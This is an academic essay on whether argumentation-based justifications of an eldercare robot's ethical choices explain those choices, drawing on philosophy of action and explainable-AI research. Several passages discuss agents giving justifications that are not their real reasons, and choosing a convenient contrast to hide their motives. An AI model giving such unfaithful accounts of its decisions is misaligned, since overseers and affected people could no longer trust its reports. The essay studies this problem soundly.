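X8 attacks three arguments because all three assume that the consequences of notifying are acceptable. X2, X5, X8 and X9 assume only v(warn), and no rule derives ¬v(warn), so nothing attacks them. Together, these four attack all of the other six. The set {X2, X5, X8, X9} is therefore the only extension under preferred, stable or grounded semantics. X2 is the only argument in the set whose conclusion is an action, and that action is warning.

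The definition of a principle rule actually yields nine rules here. Warning also meets u10's bounds against charging and u3's bounds against notifying, and notifying meets u10's bounds against charging. Adding the three missing arguments would not change which action is accepted.

### Do the accepted actions match the robot's choices?

Liao and colleagues call an action a *solution* if it comes first in some ordering that the principle allows. They claim that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that an action is a solution if and only if the argument for it belongs to at least one extension. If there is only one solution, as in S1, its argument belongs to every extension.

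The first half of the proof starts with an action *a* that comes first in an ordering. Any attack on the argument for *a* uses a clause that favours some other action, *b*. Because *a* precedes *b* in the ordering, some clause also favours *a* over *b*. That clause provides an argument against *b* that attacks the attacking argument. The argument for *a* and all these replies form an admissible set, so some preferred extension contains them.

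For the converse, suppose the argument for *a* belongs to an admissible set. If some action *b* were preferable to *a* but not vice versa, *a* would face an attack it could not counter. Liao and colleagues conclude that no such *b* exists, so an ordering can start with *a*. This step requires preference to be transitive. Otherwise, a third action might defeat *b* and so defend *a*.

The proof also relies on the winning action having an argument, but the restriction on action rules does not guarantee this. Suppose that the robot has just two options. One affects no duty, while the other satisfies readiness by one degree and violates the duty to minimise harm by two. The difference in favour of the neutral option is (0, -1, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), which satisfies u7, and the opposite difference satisfies no clause, so the robot would choose the neutral option. But this option satisfies no duty, so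 it gets no action rule and its column is not an assumption. Nothing then attacks the argument for the harmful option, and the framework accepts the wrong action. Giving every action a rule would fix this. The problem does not arise in S1, where warning is preferable to both of the actions without rules.

With these repairs, the result guarantees that the arguments defend only actions the robot could have chosen. It relates the outcome of the sort to the outcome of the argumentation, but it does not relate the steps that produce them.

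### What the robot can answer

Liao and colleagues take explanations directly from the framework. They use "justified" for what this text calls accepted. The argument for a chosen action belongs to the extension because the assumption behind it "has no attacker", or because arguments in the extension attack every attacker. For a rejected action, every extension contains an argument that attacks the argument for that action. The premises of the attacking argument are "the ethical consequence of another action and a disjunct of the principle", where a disjunct is one of the principle's ten clauses.

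The table gives the resulting answers to three questions the patient's daughter might ask. The formal answers for warning and charging are Liao and colleagues' examples, and the answer for notifying follows from the same definition.

| Question | In the formalism | In plain English |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you warn her? | X2 is in the only extension, because nothing attacks v(warn). | "The effects of a warning are acceptable here, and nothing else I could do has effects that rule it out." |
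| Why didn't you go and charge? | X5 attacks X1, and its premises u7 and v(warn) are accepted. | "A warning does more to protect her from harm, and one of my rules puts that above keeping my battery ready, even though a warning intrudes on her." |
| Why didn't you call the nurse? | X8 attacks X3, and its premises u5 and v(warn) are accepted. | "Calling the nurse would do no more to prevent harm than a warning, and it would intrude on her more." |

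The answer about warning contains very little, so Liao and colleagues add that warning satisfies the duty to minimise harm, and that this overrides its violations of the duties to do good and to respect autonomy. But the absence of attacking arguments shows only that no alternative defeated warning. Neither the definition nor the principle weighs an action's good effects against its own bad ones.

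The answer about charging is more informative because it gives a clause and a competing action. Liao and colleagues say that one degree of preventing harm outweighs one degree of readiness, even with some loss of autonomy. The duty to maximise good does not affect the comparison because both actions violate it equally. They omit that charging violates the duty to minimise harm, which further favours warning.

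The daughter might well ask why the robot did not remind her mother again. S1 has no action rule for reminding, so there is no argument for it that another argument could defeat, and the definition of a rejected action does not apply. The robot would have to cite the restriction on action rules and say that another reminder would satisfy none of its duties.

### When the perceptions conflict

So far, the construction treats the robot's perceptions as facts, as the existing robot does. Liao and colleagues add a second framework, in which the robot reasons about its situation before it reasons about what to do. In their example, S2, the sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged. The robot also has a new perception, that the battery is abnormal.

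The robot may assume that the battery is low, that it is full, and that it is not abnormal. One rule derives "not low" from "full", but only if the battery is not abnormal. Another derives "not full" from "low". A third states as a fact that the battery is abnormal. The contrary of each assumption is its negation. The table shows the six arguments.

| Argument | Assumptions | Conclusion | Attacks |
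|---|---|---|---|
| Y1 | full | full | – |
| Y2 | low | low | – |
| Y3 | not abnormal | not abnormal | – |
| Y4 | low | not full | Y1, Y5 |
| Y5 | full, not abnormal | not low | Y2, Y4 |
| Y6 | none | abnormal | Y3, Y5 |

Nothing attacks Y6, and it defeats Y5, which is the only attacker of Y2 and Y4. The single extension is {Y2, Y4, Y6}, so the robot concludes that its battery is low and abnormal. It could say, "My battery is faulty, so I don't trust the reading that it is full." Liao and colleagues call this framework acyclic, but Y4 and Y5 attack each other. There is still only one extension because Y6 defeats Y5.

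If the battery were not abnormal, the third rule and Y6 would disappear, and Y4 and Y5 would be deadlocked like the two arguments about Nixon. One preferred extension would contain "low" and another "full". Liao and colleagues define an accepted situation only when every assumption is accepted in all extensions or rejected in all of them, so the robot would have no accepted situation from which to compute an action matrix. It would need a further rule about which reading to trust.

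In S2, the robot has a settled situation, and the low battery changes the row for readiness. Charging satisfies that duty by two degrees instead of one, and reminding and engaging each violate it by two. The new matrix adds a rule to those in S1, because charging now leads seeking a task by three degrees on readiness, which is enough to satisfy clause u9. Liao and colleagues, however, report that the rules stay the same. Clause u4 still favours seeking a task over charging, so neither is preferable to the other. Warning defeats both, and the robot still warns the patient.

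With both frameworks, the daughter could ask about the robot's view of the situation as well as its choice. However, an account based on the second framework would describe reasoning that the published robot does not carry out.

### Why justification, and what is missing

Liao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation: a trace of the system's reasoning, a justification of its conclusion, and an account of its strategy. They prefer justification because a 1995 study of expert systems by Ye and Johnson found that justification changed users' attitudes towards the system most. The finding is a reason to expect justifications to persuade people, but it does not show whether they describe the decision accurately. Liao and colleagues also argue that a trace of deductive reasoning will always be opaque to some people, even if it is transparent to others. They expect systems that can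 argue for their actions to earn more trust, but do not test this.

Liao's *Argumentation-based justification and explanation in AI ethics*, the summary of a talk, first compares the arguments for different actions to justify the choice. It then draws the reasons that explain an action from the premises, conclusions and defeats of the same arguments.

Liao and colleagues leave the training cases out of the framework, so if the daughter accepts that u7 favours warning but asks why the robot has such a rule, the robot has no further argument to give her. They think adding the cases would probably help explain the choice. They also leave dialogue for later work, so the robot makes single statements rather than taking part in a discussion.

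The arguments also leave out the decision tree. The second framework ends with an accepted situation and the first begins with the finished columns of the matrix, but no rule derives the columns from the situation. The robot therefore cannot argue that a warning deserves a 1 for minimising harm in S1, even though its whole case against charging depends on that number.

### Which arguments matter for acceptance?

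In a framework with hundreds of arguments, an accepted conclusion may depend on a long chain of attacks and replies. Argumentation researchers have looked for general ways to select the arguments that matter. A small part of Hal's case is enough to compare their main proposals. Danger, the argument that Hal puts Carla's life at risk, attacks Necessity, the argument that he may take her insulin to save his own life. Compensation and Supply each attack Danger. If we ignore values, the only extension contains Necessity, Compensation and Supply.

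Fan and Toni proposed an influential definition in 2015, which *Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (2019) restates. An argument defends another if the two are the same, if it attacks one of the other's attackers, or if a chain of such defences connects them. An explanation of an argument is an admissible set that contains it and whose members all defend it. Necessity has three explanations, which combine it with Compensation, with Supply, or with both. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes these sets as explanations "in the sense of being justifications". Each set shows that a reasoner may accept the argument, but not which reply was decisive.

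*Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity, which this definition conflates. A set of arguments is *sufficient* if it is conflict-free, is relevant to the conclusion, and defends the conclusion against every attacker. An argument is *necessary* if no admissible set contains the conclusion without it. Compensation and Supply are each sufficient for Necessity, but neither is necessary for it.

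In the most recent proposal, *Beyond But-for Test*, Liu, Shao and Liao (2026) look for causes by considering what would happen if an argument's status changed. They start from the simplest such test, which counts an argument as a cause if the conclusion would have failed without it. Neither reply to Danger passes this test, because if one is removed, the other still protects Necessity. Liu and colleagues therefore let several arguments change at once, and they count Compensation and Supply together as the cause.

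The definition of a cause also allows some arguments to keep their actual status while others change. In the main example, an argument α protects the conclusion by attacking its attacker. It also attacks a backup argument that would otherwise protect the conclusion. If α is rejected, the backup is accepted and the conclusion still holds, so the simple test does not identify α as a cause. If α is rejected but the backup is kept rejected, as it actually is, the conclusion falls, so α counts as a cause. This definition comes from Halpern and Pearl's work on causation.

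Liu and colleagues compare their method with Borg and Bex's two notions and two other methods. Root reasons, which Liao and van der Torre introduced in 2024, trace a conclusion back to defenders that are unattacked or defend themselves. A method by Alfano and colleagues looks for the most similar extension in which the conclusion has a different status. The table, worked out from the definitions, shows which accepted arguments each method selects.

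| Method | For Necessity | For warning in S1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and Toni | Necessity with Compensation, with Supply, or with both | the argument for warning itself |
| Borg and Bex, sufficient | Compensation, Supply, or both | none |
| Borg and Bex, necessary | none | none |
| Root reasons | Compensation and Supply | none |
| Alfano and colleagues | none, as there is only one extension | none, as there is only one extension |
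| Liu and colleagues | Compensation and Supply jointly, or Necessity itself | the argument for warning itself |

Liu and colleagues make a good case that their method is more selective, but they judge it by intuitions about small, hand-built examples. They have not yet studied how hard the causes are to compute, and their condition was designed for models without cycles.

Other work aims to keep explanations from being circular or long. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) describes *strong* admissibility, under which no argument may defend itself, as a way to avoid circularity. *Strong Admissibility, a Tractable Algorithmic Approach (proofs)* (2022) presents two fast algorithms that find fairly small strongly admissible sets, although they cannot guarantee a result close to the smallest. Explanations can also address change. *Change in Quantitative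 Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) explains why the relative strength of two arguments has changed, which would suit a daughter who wants to know why the robot reminded her mother at noon and warned her an hour later.

For the robot's chosen action in S1, the methods in the table return either nothing or the argument for warning itself. Borg and Bex prove that an accepted argument has no sufficient set exactly when nothing attacks it. These methods explain how a conclusion is defended against objections, and the framework contains no objection to warning.

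They are more informative when the question is why the robot did not charge its battery. In the framework that Liao and colleagues present, X5 is necessary, in Borg and Bex's sense, for rejecting charging, because without it the argument for charging would be accepted. This fits the answer that cites u7. But X5 is necessary only because the list of rules omits u10. If u10 is added, either u7 or u10 is enough to defeat charging, so neither is necessary. Liu and colleagues' definition of a cause, which also covers rejected arguments, would count the two arguments from warning, one based on u7 and the other on u10, together as a cause.

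## What separates an explanation of a rule-governed decision from a justification?

An argumentation framework can show which arguments a conclusion depends on, but without information about the agent, it cannot show whether the agent's action depended on the same arguments. Philosophers of action have long studied this question in people, because a person may have several good reasons for what she does and act on only one of them, or on none.

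### Reasons that favour, motivate and explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), an entry by Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, distinguishes three roles a reason can play. A *normative* reason favours an action. A *motivating* reason is a consideration in light of which the agent acts. An *explanatory* reason explains why the agent acted.

Suppose a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a reason in its favour, and an honest Chancellor may introduce it for that reason. A corrupt one may introduce it because it will benefit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar drinks. The effect on children's health still counts in favour of the tax, though her motive does not. If someone asks why she introduced it and she cites obesity, she gives a sound justification but a false explanation.

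Motivating and explanatory reasons differ when an agent is mistaken. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. He is thinking about her conduct rather than his own beliefs, so her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason. But Desdemona was faithful, and on one common view, something that never happened cannot explain anything, so the fact that Othello believed it explains the killing. His jealousy also helps to explain it, although he does not treat his jealousy as a reason to kill her. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, by Alvarez alone, lists "operative reason" as another name for a motivating reason.

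The difference matters for any agent that relies on records or sensors. If a chart wrongly shows that a patient missed a dose, a nurse may give her a second one. The nurse's operative reason is the missed dose, but the full explanation includes the faulty chart. Someone who heard only the operative reason would not learn that the chart needs correcting.

A reason for an action does not by itself make the action right. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it would cause may be a stronger reason not to. To justify an action, all things considered, one has to show that the reasons for it withstand the reasons against it. One also has to say which standard one is using, since the relevant norms may be moral, legal, prudential or those of etiquette.

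Justifying an action is also different from excusing it. In Alvarez's example, a host offers his guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. His ignorance explains what he did and may free him from blame, but on the view that only the facts can justify an action, it does not justify serving the cake.

### Davidson's argument about "because"

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson argues that an agent's reason for an action is a cause of it. A reason, on his analysis, combines a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, which may be a desire, a value or a sense of duty, with a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. If he also alerts a prowler by flipping the switch, this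 desire and belief explain why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, even though the two were a single action.

Davidson grants that every such reason justifies the action in the "somewhat anaemic" sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. This is much weaker than showing that the action was right. An older article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man called Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires lead him to do something entirely pointless. His reasons explain what he is doing, and he sees something in its favour, but nothing justifies it. Philosophers who debate whether explaining an action is a way of justifying it usually mean justification in the weak sense.

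Davidson's main argument is that a justification, even in the weak sense, leaves something out, because a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, yet not perform it for that reason. D'Oro rejects Davidson's conclusion, but in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist* she illustrates the point with an example from her own life. She accepted an invitation to a conference in Dublin on metaphilosophy, which she cared about, and she had also always wanted to see Dublin. Either reason makes sense of the trip. Her partner asked afterwards whether she had had a nice holiday, because he suspected that she had gone to see Dublin and had only later made up the conference theme as her reason.

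If he was right, both reasons favoured the trip but she acted on only one of them. Davidson argues that the difference must lie in the word "because", as in "she went because she wanted to see Dublin". We can stretch the notion of justification to include this "because", but we still have to say what it means. Davidson answers that the reason a person acts on is the one that caused the action. He does not claim to have proved this, but supports it by arguing that no one has offered another account of what connects a reason with the action it explains.

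### The case for intelligibility without causes

Many of Davidson's contemporaries thought that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. Serious arguments supported the earlier view, and they bear directly on rule-governed decisions.

William Dray argued in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957) that historians explain actions by showing that they were appropriate, and that they do not need laws or causes to do so. A historian who explains why a general retreated sets out the general's aims, his view of the situation and his options, until the reader can see that retreat was the thing to do. The historian relies on a principle of the form "in a situation like this, the thing to do is X". This principle sets a standard that people can fail to meet, so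 another general who stands and fights in the same position does not refute it, although such a counterexample would refute a law of nature.

Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), held that behaviour has a meaning only where there is a right and a wrong way of doing it, and so only where there are rules. Moving a small piece of wood across a board counts as a knight's move because of the rules of chess. Someone with a complete account of the player's nerves and muscles would know how the piece reached its square but not that anyone was playing a game. Someone who knows the player moved the knight to attack the queen already understands the move, and a description of the muscles would not help them understand it better.

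A. I. Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand what he is doing once we see it as signalling, which depends on the practices of driving. Melden also objected to explaining the action causally. A cause must be logically distinct from its effect, he argued, but the driver's reason is part of what makes his movement a signal. He thought a causal account would turn the driver into a helpless victim of events inside him.

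Davidson answers the logical objection by noting that people often describe events in terms of their causes. The word "burn", for example, describes an injury by its cause, yet heat still caused the injury. He answers the objection that causes would make the driver a helpless victim by pointing out that a cause need not be another agent who pushes the driver around. The driver's own beliefs and wants can cause the action, and when they do, the action is his.

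In the early 1960s, Carl Hempel replied to Dray that if retreat was appropriate, we have grounds for thinking that the general ought to have retreated, but none for thinking that he did. To explain the retreat, the historian must add that the general was disposed to do what was appropriate. This is an empirical claim and may be false. Hempel thought it brought general laws back into the explanation. Davidson credits Hempel as an early supporter of the causal view but disagrees with him about the role of laws.

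Davidson argues that we can know that one event caused another without knowing a law that connects events of those kinds. Anyone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, although hardly anyone could predict which blows will break which windows. Similarly, a person can be right that a threat made her hand over the money without knowing any law about how people respond to threats.

Melden's example of the driver has a similar gap. Suppose the driver is approaching a turn, knows he should signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. All of this could be true even if he raised his arm to wave to a friend. The rules of the road give him a reason to raise it, but they do not show that he did so for that reason.

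D'Oro, who gives the best recent defence of the older view, argues that reasons work the same way before and after an action. Beforehand, the agent uses them to see the action as the rational thing to do, and afterwards an interpreter does the same. Neither is describing a psychological process. To find someone's real reason, we look for the one that makes most sense of the action given everything else we know about the person. If Maria cycles to work, belongs to the Green Party, recycles religiously and switches off her appliances at night, she probably cycles to help the environment.

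If Maria also wants to lose weight, D'Oro asks whether Maria would still cycle if she were naturally thin. D'Oro would also ask whether she herself would have gone to the conference if it had been held in Reading. Such questions settle most cases, but D'Oro admits that her method cannot decide between two reasons when both make equally good sense and the questions have no clear answer. She does not think this refutes the method, since utilitarianism likewise cannot choose between two actions that would produce equal happiness. In her view, bringing in causes to decide would be like settling a tied tennis set with a game of football.

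The philosopher Alfred Mele, whose position D'Oro reports, objects that this misunderstands the problem. He asks what makes it true that she went for one reason rather than the other, even if no one can ever find out which. His argument is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to know how a decision came about. If it is true that she would have stayed at home had the conference been in Reading, something about her must make it true, and that something is hard to distinguish from a cause. Winch and Melden are still right that a causal history is not enough, since we could not learn what the driver did from a trace that never mentioned signalling. But we also need to know what made him do it.

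The causal view, which the 2009 edition of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry called dominant, has a well-known difficulty that Davidson himself raised. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the loosening and would have made sense of it, but he did not let go intentionally. The reason therefore has to cause the action "in the right way". Speaks (2004), in the course notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The example at least shows that a consideration can affect what an agent does without being the reason for which the agent does it.

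People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In another of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive led to the act. So even a sincere report of one's reason for acting is only evidence of what that reason was.

### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

When a decision is supposed to follow from a rule, we can ask whether the rule had any part in it. The philosopher W. V. Quine drew the relevant distinction in a 1970 essay on linguistics. Behaviour *fits* a rule if it conforms to the rule, but it is *guided* by the rule only if the person knows the rule and can state it. A planet's orbit, for example, fits the laws of motion but is not guided by them. Two different sets of grammatical rules may allow exactly the same sentences, so a native speaker's behaviour fits both. Quine thought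 that linguists who said speakers were unconsciously guided by one set and not the other needed some evidence beyond the fit.

Suppose that a loan officer's past decisions all fit the rule "refuse if the repayments would take more than 40 per cent of the applicant's income". Suppose also that the applicants over this limit all lived in one district, and that no other applicants lived there. Her decisions would then fit the rule "refuse people from that district" equally well. We could not tell from her record which rule she used, or whether she used either.

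More records would help here, since an applicant from another district will eventually exceed the limit. But Saul Kripke, in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, argued that no quantity of past behaviour can settle the matter completely. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she had always meant another function, "quus":

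x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise, x quus y = 5.

All her earlier answers fit both functions, so if she had meant quus, she should now have answered 5. Kripke argued that her dispositions don't settle which function she meant either, because they are finite and include dispositions to make mistakes. The problem goes back to Wittgenstein's remark that any course of action accords with a rule on some interpretation of it. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein's solution is that a person follows a rule correctly only by the standards of a community, and hers would correct her if she answered 5.

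When a system stores its rule and consults it, one can look beyond its record of behaviour. There are several things to check:

- The rule exists somewhere in a form that the step that makes the decision can use.
- The step reads the rule in the course of the decision. A manual that stays on the shelf guides no one.
- If someone changes the rule and nothing else, the decisions change in the way the new rule requires. If the limit drops from 40 to 30 per cent overnight, an applicant at 35 per cent should now receive a refusal.
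- If someone prevents the step from reading the rule, the decision fails or changes. If it stays the same in every case, some other process is probably producing it.

The third check is the most informative because it distinguishes the rule from other explanations that fit the same record. An officer who really went by district would ignore the new limit. The check also distinguishes a program that applies the rule from one that looks up answers in a prepared table. The two may give identical answers, but changing the rule would affect only the first until someone rewrote the table.

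Part of Kripke's problem remains. A stored rule is a string of symbols, and its effect depends on the machinery that reads it. Kripke also pointed out that machines break down. We cannot tell from a machine's behaviour alone which of its outputs are malfunctions, because that depends on what its designers intended it to do. The checks can therefore establish which rule, as the machine reads it, produced a decision, but not whether it was the rule the designers meant or a good one.

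### Arguing for a claim and explaining a fact

Justifications and explanations often use the same words, because both can take the form "A because B". In a justification, A is in doubt and B is supposed to support it, whereas in an explanation, both sides already accept A and B is supposed to show why it is so.

"There will be a storm, because the barometer is falling" is a good argument. Once everyone can see the storm, no one needs the barometer as evidence, and its fall does not explain the storm either. The drop in air pressure explains both the barometer's fall and the storm. A fact can therefore be an excellent reason to believe something without being part of why it is true.

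Decisions produce a further confusion, because the same reason can be offered as an explanation or a justification. Take a loan officer who tells an applicant she refused the loan "because the repayments would take half your income." The applicant already knows that the loan was refused, so an account of why the officer refused it is an explanation. If the applicant disputes that the refusal was right, an argument that it was right is a justification. The officer's reason can serve as either, so the applicant has to work out which she means, and may think she has both explained the refusal and shown that it was right.

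An accepted argument in an argumentation framework supports its conclusion, but it explains the agent's action only if its premises contributed to the decision.

### What would have happened otherwise

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation should tell us how the thing explained would have been different if the conditions had been different. The test is an *intervention*, which changes one factor without affecting the outcome by any route other than through that factor. Forcing a barometer's needle upwards would not prevent a storm, so the reading does not explain the storm, whereas raising the air pressure itself would change the weather.

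Woodward's account gives content to the "because" that Davidson left as a bare causal link. It also explains why D'Oro's questions about Reading and a naturally thin Maria work as well as they do. She presents them as questions about what makes sense of a person, but on Woodward's account they are also tests for causes, so the two camps would often gather the same evidence.

Machine-learning researchers use a related idea in *counterfactual explanations*, such as telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), these have become the standard way of helping people understand and respond to algorithmic decisions. An algorithm searches for the smallest change to the input that would change the output. The result is easy to understand,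 takes little computation and is available even when no one can interpret the model. Under certain conditions, it also identifies factors that made a difference to the decision.

Huang and Grote doubt that a counterfactual explanation gives people enough information to challenge a decision. If a clerk has typed an applicant's income of $30,000 as $3,000, it may be true that a higher income would have secured the loan. This tells the applicant that the model depends on income, but it doesn't reveal the typing error unless it includes the figure the bank used. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals and compare the results with their suspicions.

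Backup reasons cause the same problem here as they do among arguments, and the solution Liu and colleagues adopted works here too. Suppose an officer refuses a loan because the repayments are too high, but would otherwise have refused it because of the applicant's accent. Lower repayments would change his decision only if his dislike of the accent were kept from influencing it.

What counts as an explanation depends on the alternative the questioner has in mind. According to an old story, a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of, say, grocery shops. His answer was true, and it identified something that affected his choice of target, but not the choice the priest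 was asking about. Philosophers call the alternative a *contrast*. Questioners often leave it unstated, so an agent with something to hide can choose the contrast that suits it.

### How computing researchers draw the line

Writers on automated decisions have adopted the distinction between explanation and justification, but they do not all define it the same way. In their 2017 survey of explanation and justification in machine learning, Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton describe a justification as an account of why a decision is good, whether or not it shows how the system made the decision. People can therefore justify a system's output even if no one can interpret the system.

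Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer define an explanation as a description of the system that depends only on the system, and a justification as a normative account that appeals to a standard outside it. This definition is useful because anyone justifying a decision must state the standard they are using. If one bank justifies refusing a loan by its own profits and another by the applicant's interests, they are making different claims, even if both cite the same income.

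Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, separates explainability from justifiability using a distinction from the philosophy of science. Explainability belongs to the context of discovery, which is how a scientist came upon a hypothesis, perhaps in a dream. Justifiability belongs to the context of justification, which is what supports the hypothesis. If a bank tells a customer that his age of 55 contributed 40 per cent towards his rejection, he learns something about how the system reached the result, but not whether the bank may count his age against him. Górski regards justifiability as the higher standard and argues that a right to explanation should cover both.

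The analogy with science is imperfect because the origin of a decision about a person matters more than the origin of a hypothesis. A hypothesis that came from a dream is just as good if experiments support it, so scientists can usually forget where it came from. But if the bank rejected the customer for his age, he has a complaint even if the bank later finds a sound reason that would have led to the same result. He needs an explanation to make that complaint, and the bank's justification would tend to hide the grounds for it.

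Kate Vredenburgh's 2022 defence of a right to explanation covers both causal and normative explanations of the rules that institutions apply. A causal explanation tells a person how the rules led to the decision. A normative one tells her what is supposed to justify having those rules. According to Huang and Grote, Vredenburgh bases the right on people's interest in speaking up for themselves in an informed way, and being able to contest decisions is central to this. Someone who has only the causal explanation can point out that a bank misapplied its rule, while someone who also has the normative one can argue that the rule does not serve its purpose.

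Huang and Grote use "justification" for whether it is defensible to use a model at all, given its reliability, fairness and legitimacy, rather than for whether a single decision is defensible. A bank might be justified in this sense in using a model with an excellent record, even though the model might refuse a particular applicant in error. That applicant wants to know about her own case, and evidence about the model's record would be of little help.

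Pat Langley's 2019 notion of *justified agency* is the most demanding of these. An agent has it if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them. Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can follow norms and explain its decisions needs nothing more to qualify. If "explains" has its ordinary meaning, an agent that made a decision for other reasons and then found a norm to fit it would not qualify, however well it behaved.

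None of these definitions lets a reader tell from an account's wording whether it is faithful. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with written records of decisions. It separates a record's fidelity, which is whether it truly reports the decision, from the merits of the decision. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each with one defect, and ran them through an automatic format check. The check rejected every variant that lacked a required entry and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and several other entries were present but blank. Brandes added stricter checks, but a false record can pass all of them. He chose the defects himself, so the numbers don't measure how often real records are faulty. Whatever the numbers, such checks cannot establish that a record is faithful, because fidelity depends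 on something outside the record.

### Four questions to put to any account

The bank in the earlier example refuses loans when the repayments would take more than 40 per cent of an applicant's income, and we can assume that this rule is sound. One applicant's repayments would take half her income. Officer A calculates this and refuses the loan for that reason. Officer B, at another branch, never opens her file and refuses her the loan because he dislikes her accent. The table sorts the accounts they might give her.

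| | Explains the refusal | Does not explain the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Justifies the refusal** | Officer A: "The repayments would take half your income." | Officer B: "The repayments would take half your income." |
| **Does not justify the refusal** | Officer B: "I didn't like your accent." | Officer B: "You missed payments on an earlier loan." (She has never had one.) |

The two accounts in the top row are identical, so the applicant cannot tell them apart by reading more carefully. Four questions help sort accounts like these.

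*Did the cited reason affect the decision?* Officer A refused because of the repayments. Officer B did not know what the repayments were, so they could not have been B's reason. Evidence has to come from the decision itself, such as a record of whether and when the officer opened the file. A well-written account is not such evidence, because an officer who decided without opening the file could write one afterwards.

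*Would changing the reason have changed the choice?* If the repayments had been a third of the applicant's income, Officer A would have approved the loan and Officer B would not. A reason can be operative even when the answer is no, because the agent may have a backup reason, like the officer who would have fallen back on the accent. A yes supports the claim that the reason was operative but does not prove it. The climber's want, for example, made a difference to his grip but was not a reason on which he acted.

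*Does the account address the contrast the person has in mind?* Officer A's account, that the repayments were over the limit, explains why he refused the loan instead of approving it. But the applicant may want to know why he refused it instead of offering a smaller one. His account would then be true but wouldn't answer her question, since a smaller loan might have brought the repayments under the limit.

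An explanation of a decision, unlike a justification, can be true even if the decision was wrong. "I refused because the repayments would take half your income" explains how Officer A's refusal came about, and it could be true even if the 40 per cent limit were foolish. "It was right to refuse, because the repayments would take half your income" justifies the refusal, so evidence that the limit is foolish would count against it. A log showing that the officer never opened the file would count against the explanation but not the justification.

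## Do the robot's justifications explain its choices?

Liao and colleagues published the robot's action matrix for S1 and all ten clauses of its principle, so anyone can change a number and work out what the robot would have done instead. The results for the eldercare robot below are calculations from those figures, not observations of the physical machine. The published account does not specify which sorting routine the robot uses.

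### Changing what a warning achieves

The robot defends the warning by citing the duty to minimise harm, and this duty made a difference to the choice. Warning scores 1 on this duty. If a warning did nothing to protect the patient and scored -1, as charging does, the difference between notifying and warning would be (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, -1, 0), which satisfies u7. The opposite difference would satisfy no clause. Notifying also beats the other four actions, so the robot would call the nurse. A drop from 1 to 0 would have the same effect, because u7 requires a lead of only one degree.

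Whether the harm values explain the robot's choice depends on which alternative the daughter has in mind. If she thinks the robot should have left her mother alone, they explain why it intervened. Had neither warning nor notifying protected her mother, both would have scored -1 for harm, and seeking a task would have ranked first. But warning her mother and calling the nurse protect her mother equally, so autonomy, not harm, explains why the robot chose to warn. If warning intruded as much as notifying does, the two columns would be identical, u5 would hold in both directions, and neither action would be preferable.

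Warning would still beat charging if it scored 0 for harm, because charging scores -1 and a lead of one degree is enough. The preference reverses only if warning scores -1. The choice depended on warning's lead over charging, and half of that lead comes from the harm that charging would allow.

The next table shows the effect of lowering each of warning's seven values by one degree, one at a time, with everything else in S1 unchanged.

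| Duty | Warning's value | Lowered to | Result (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | 0 | -1 | notify |
| Maintain readiness | 0 | -1 | warn, as before |
| Minimise harm | 1 | 0 | notify |
| Maximise good | -1 | -2 | no clear winner: warn and seek task, neither preferable |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | -1 | notify |
| Respect autonomy | -1 | -2 | no clear winner: warn and notify tie |
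| Prevent immobility | 0 | -1 | no clear winner: warn and notify, neither preferable |

Six of the seven duties pass the test, which is too many for a useful answer. The robot would have chosen differently if warning the mother broke a commitment, but no one would tell the daughter that the robot warned her mother because doing so broke no commitment. The test finds everything the choice depended on, including conditions that only had to stay as they were. The contrast in the daughter's question determines which of these are worth mentioning.

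Readiness is the only duty that fails the test, yet it appears in the answer about charging as the consideration that harm outweighs. "Outweighs" wrongly suggests that the robot weighed harm against readiness. In fact, u7 allows any loss of readiness, and the robot would still have chosen to warn if charging had served readiness by two degrees.

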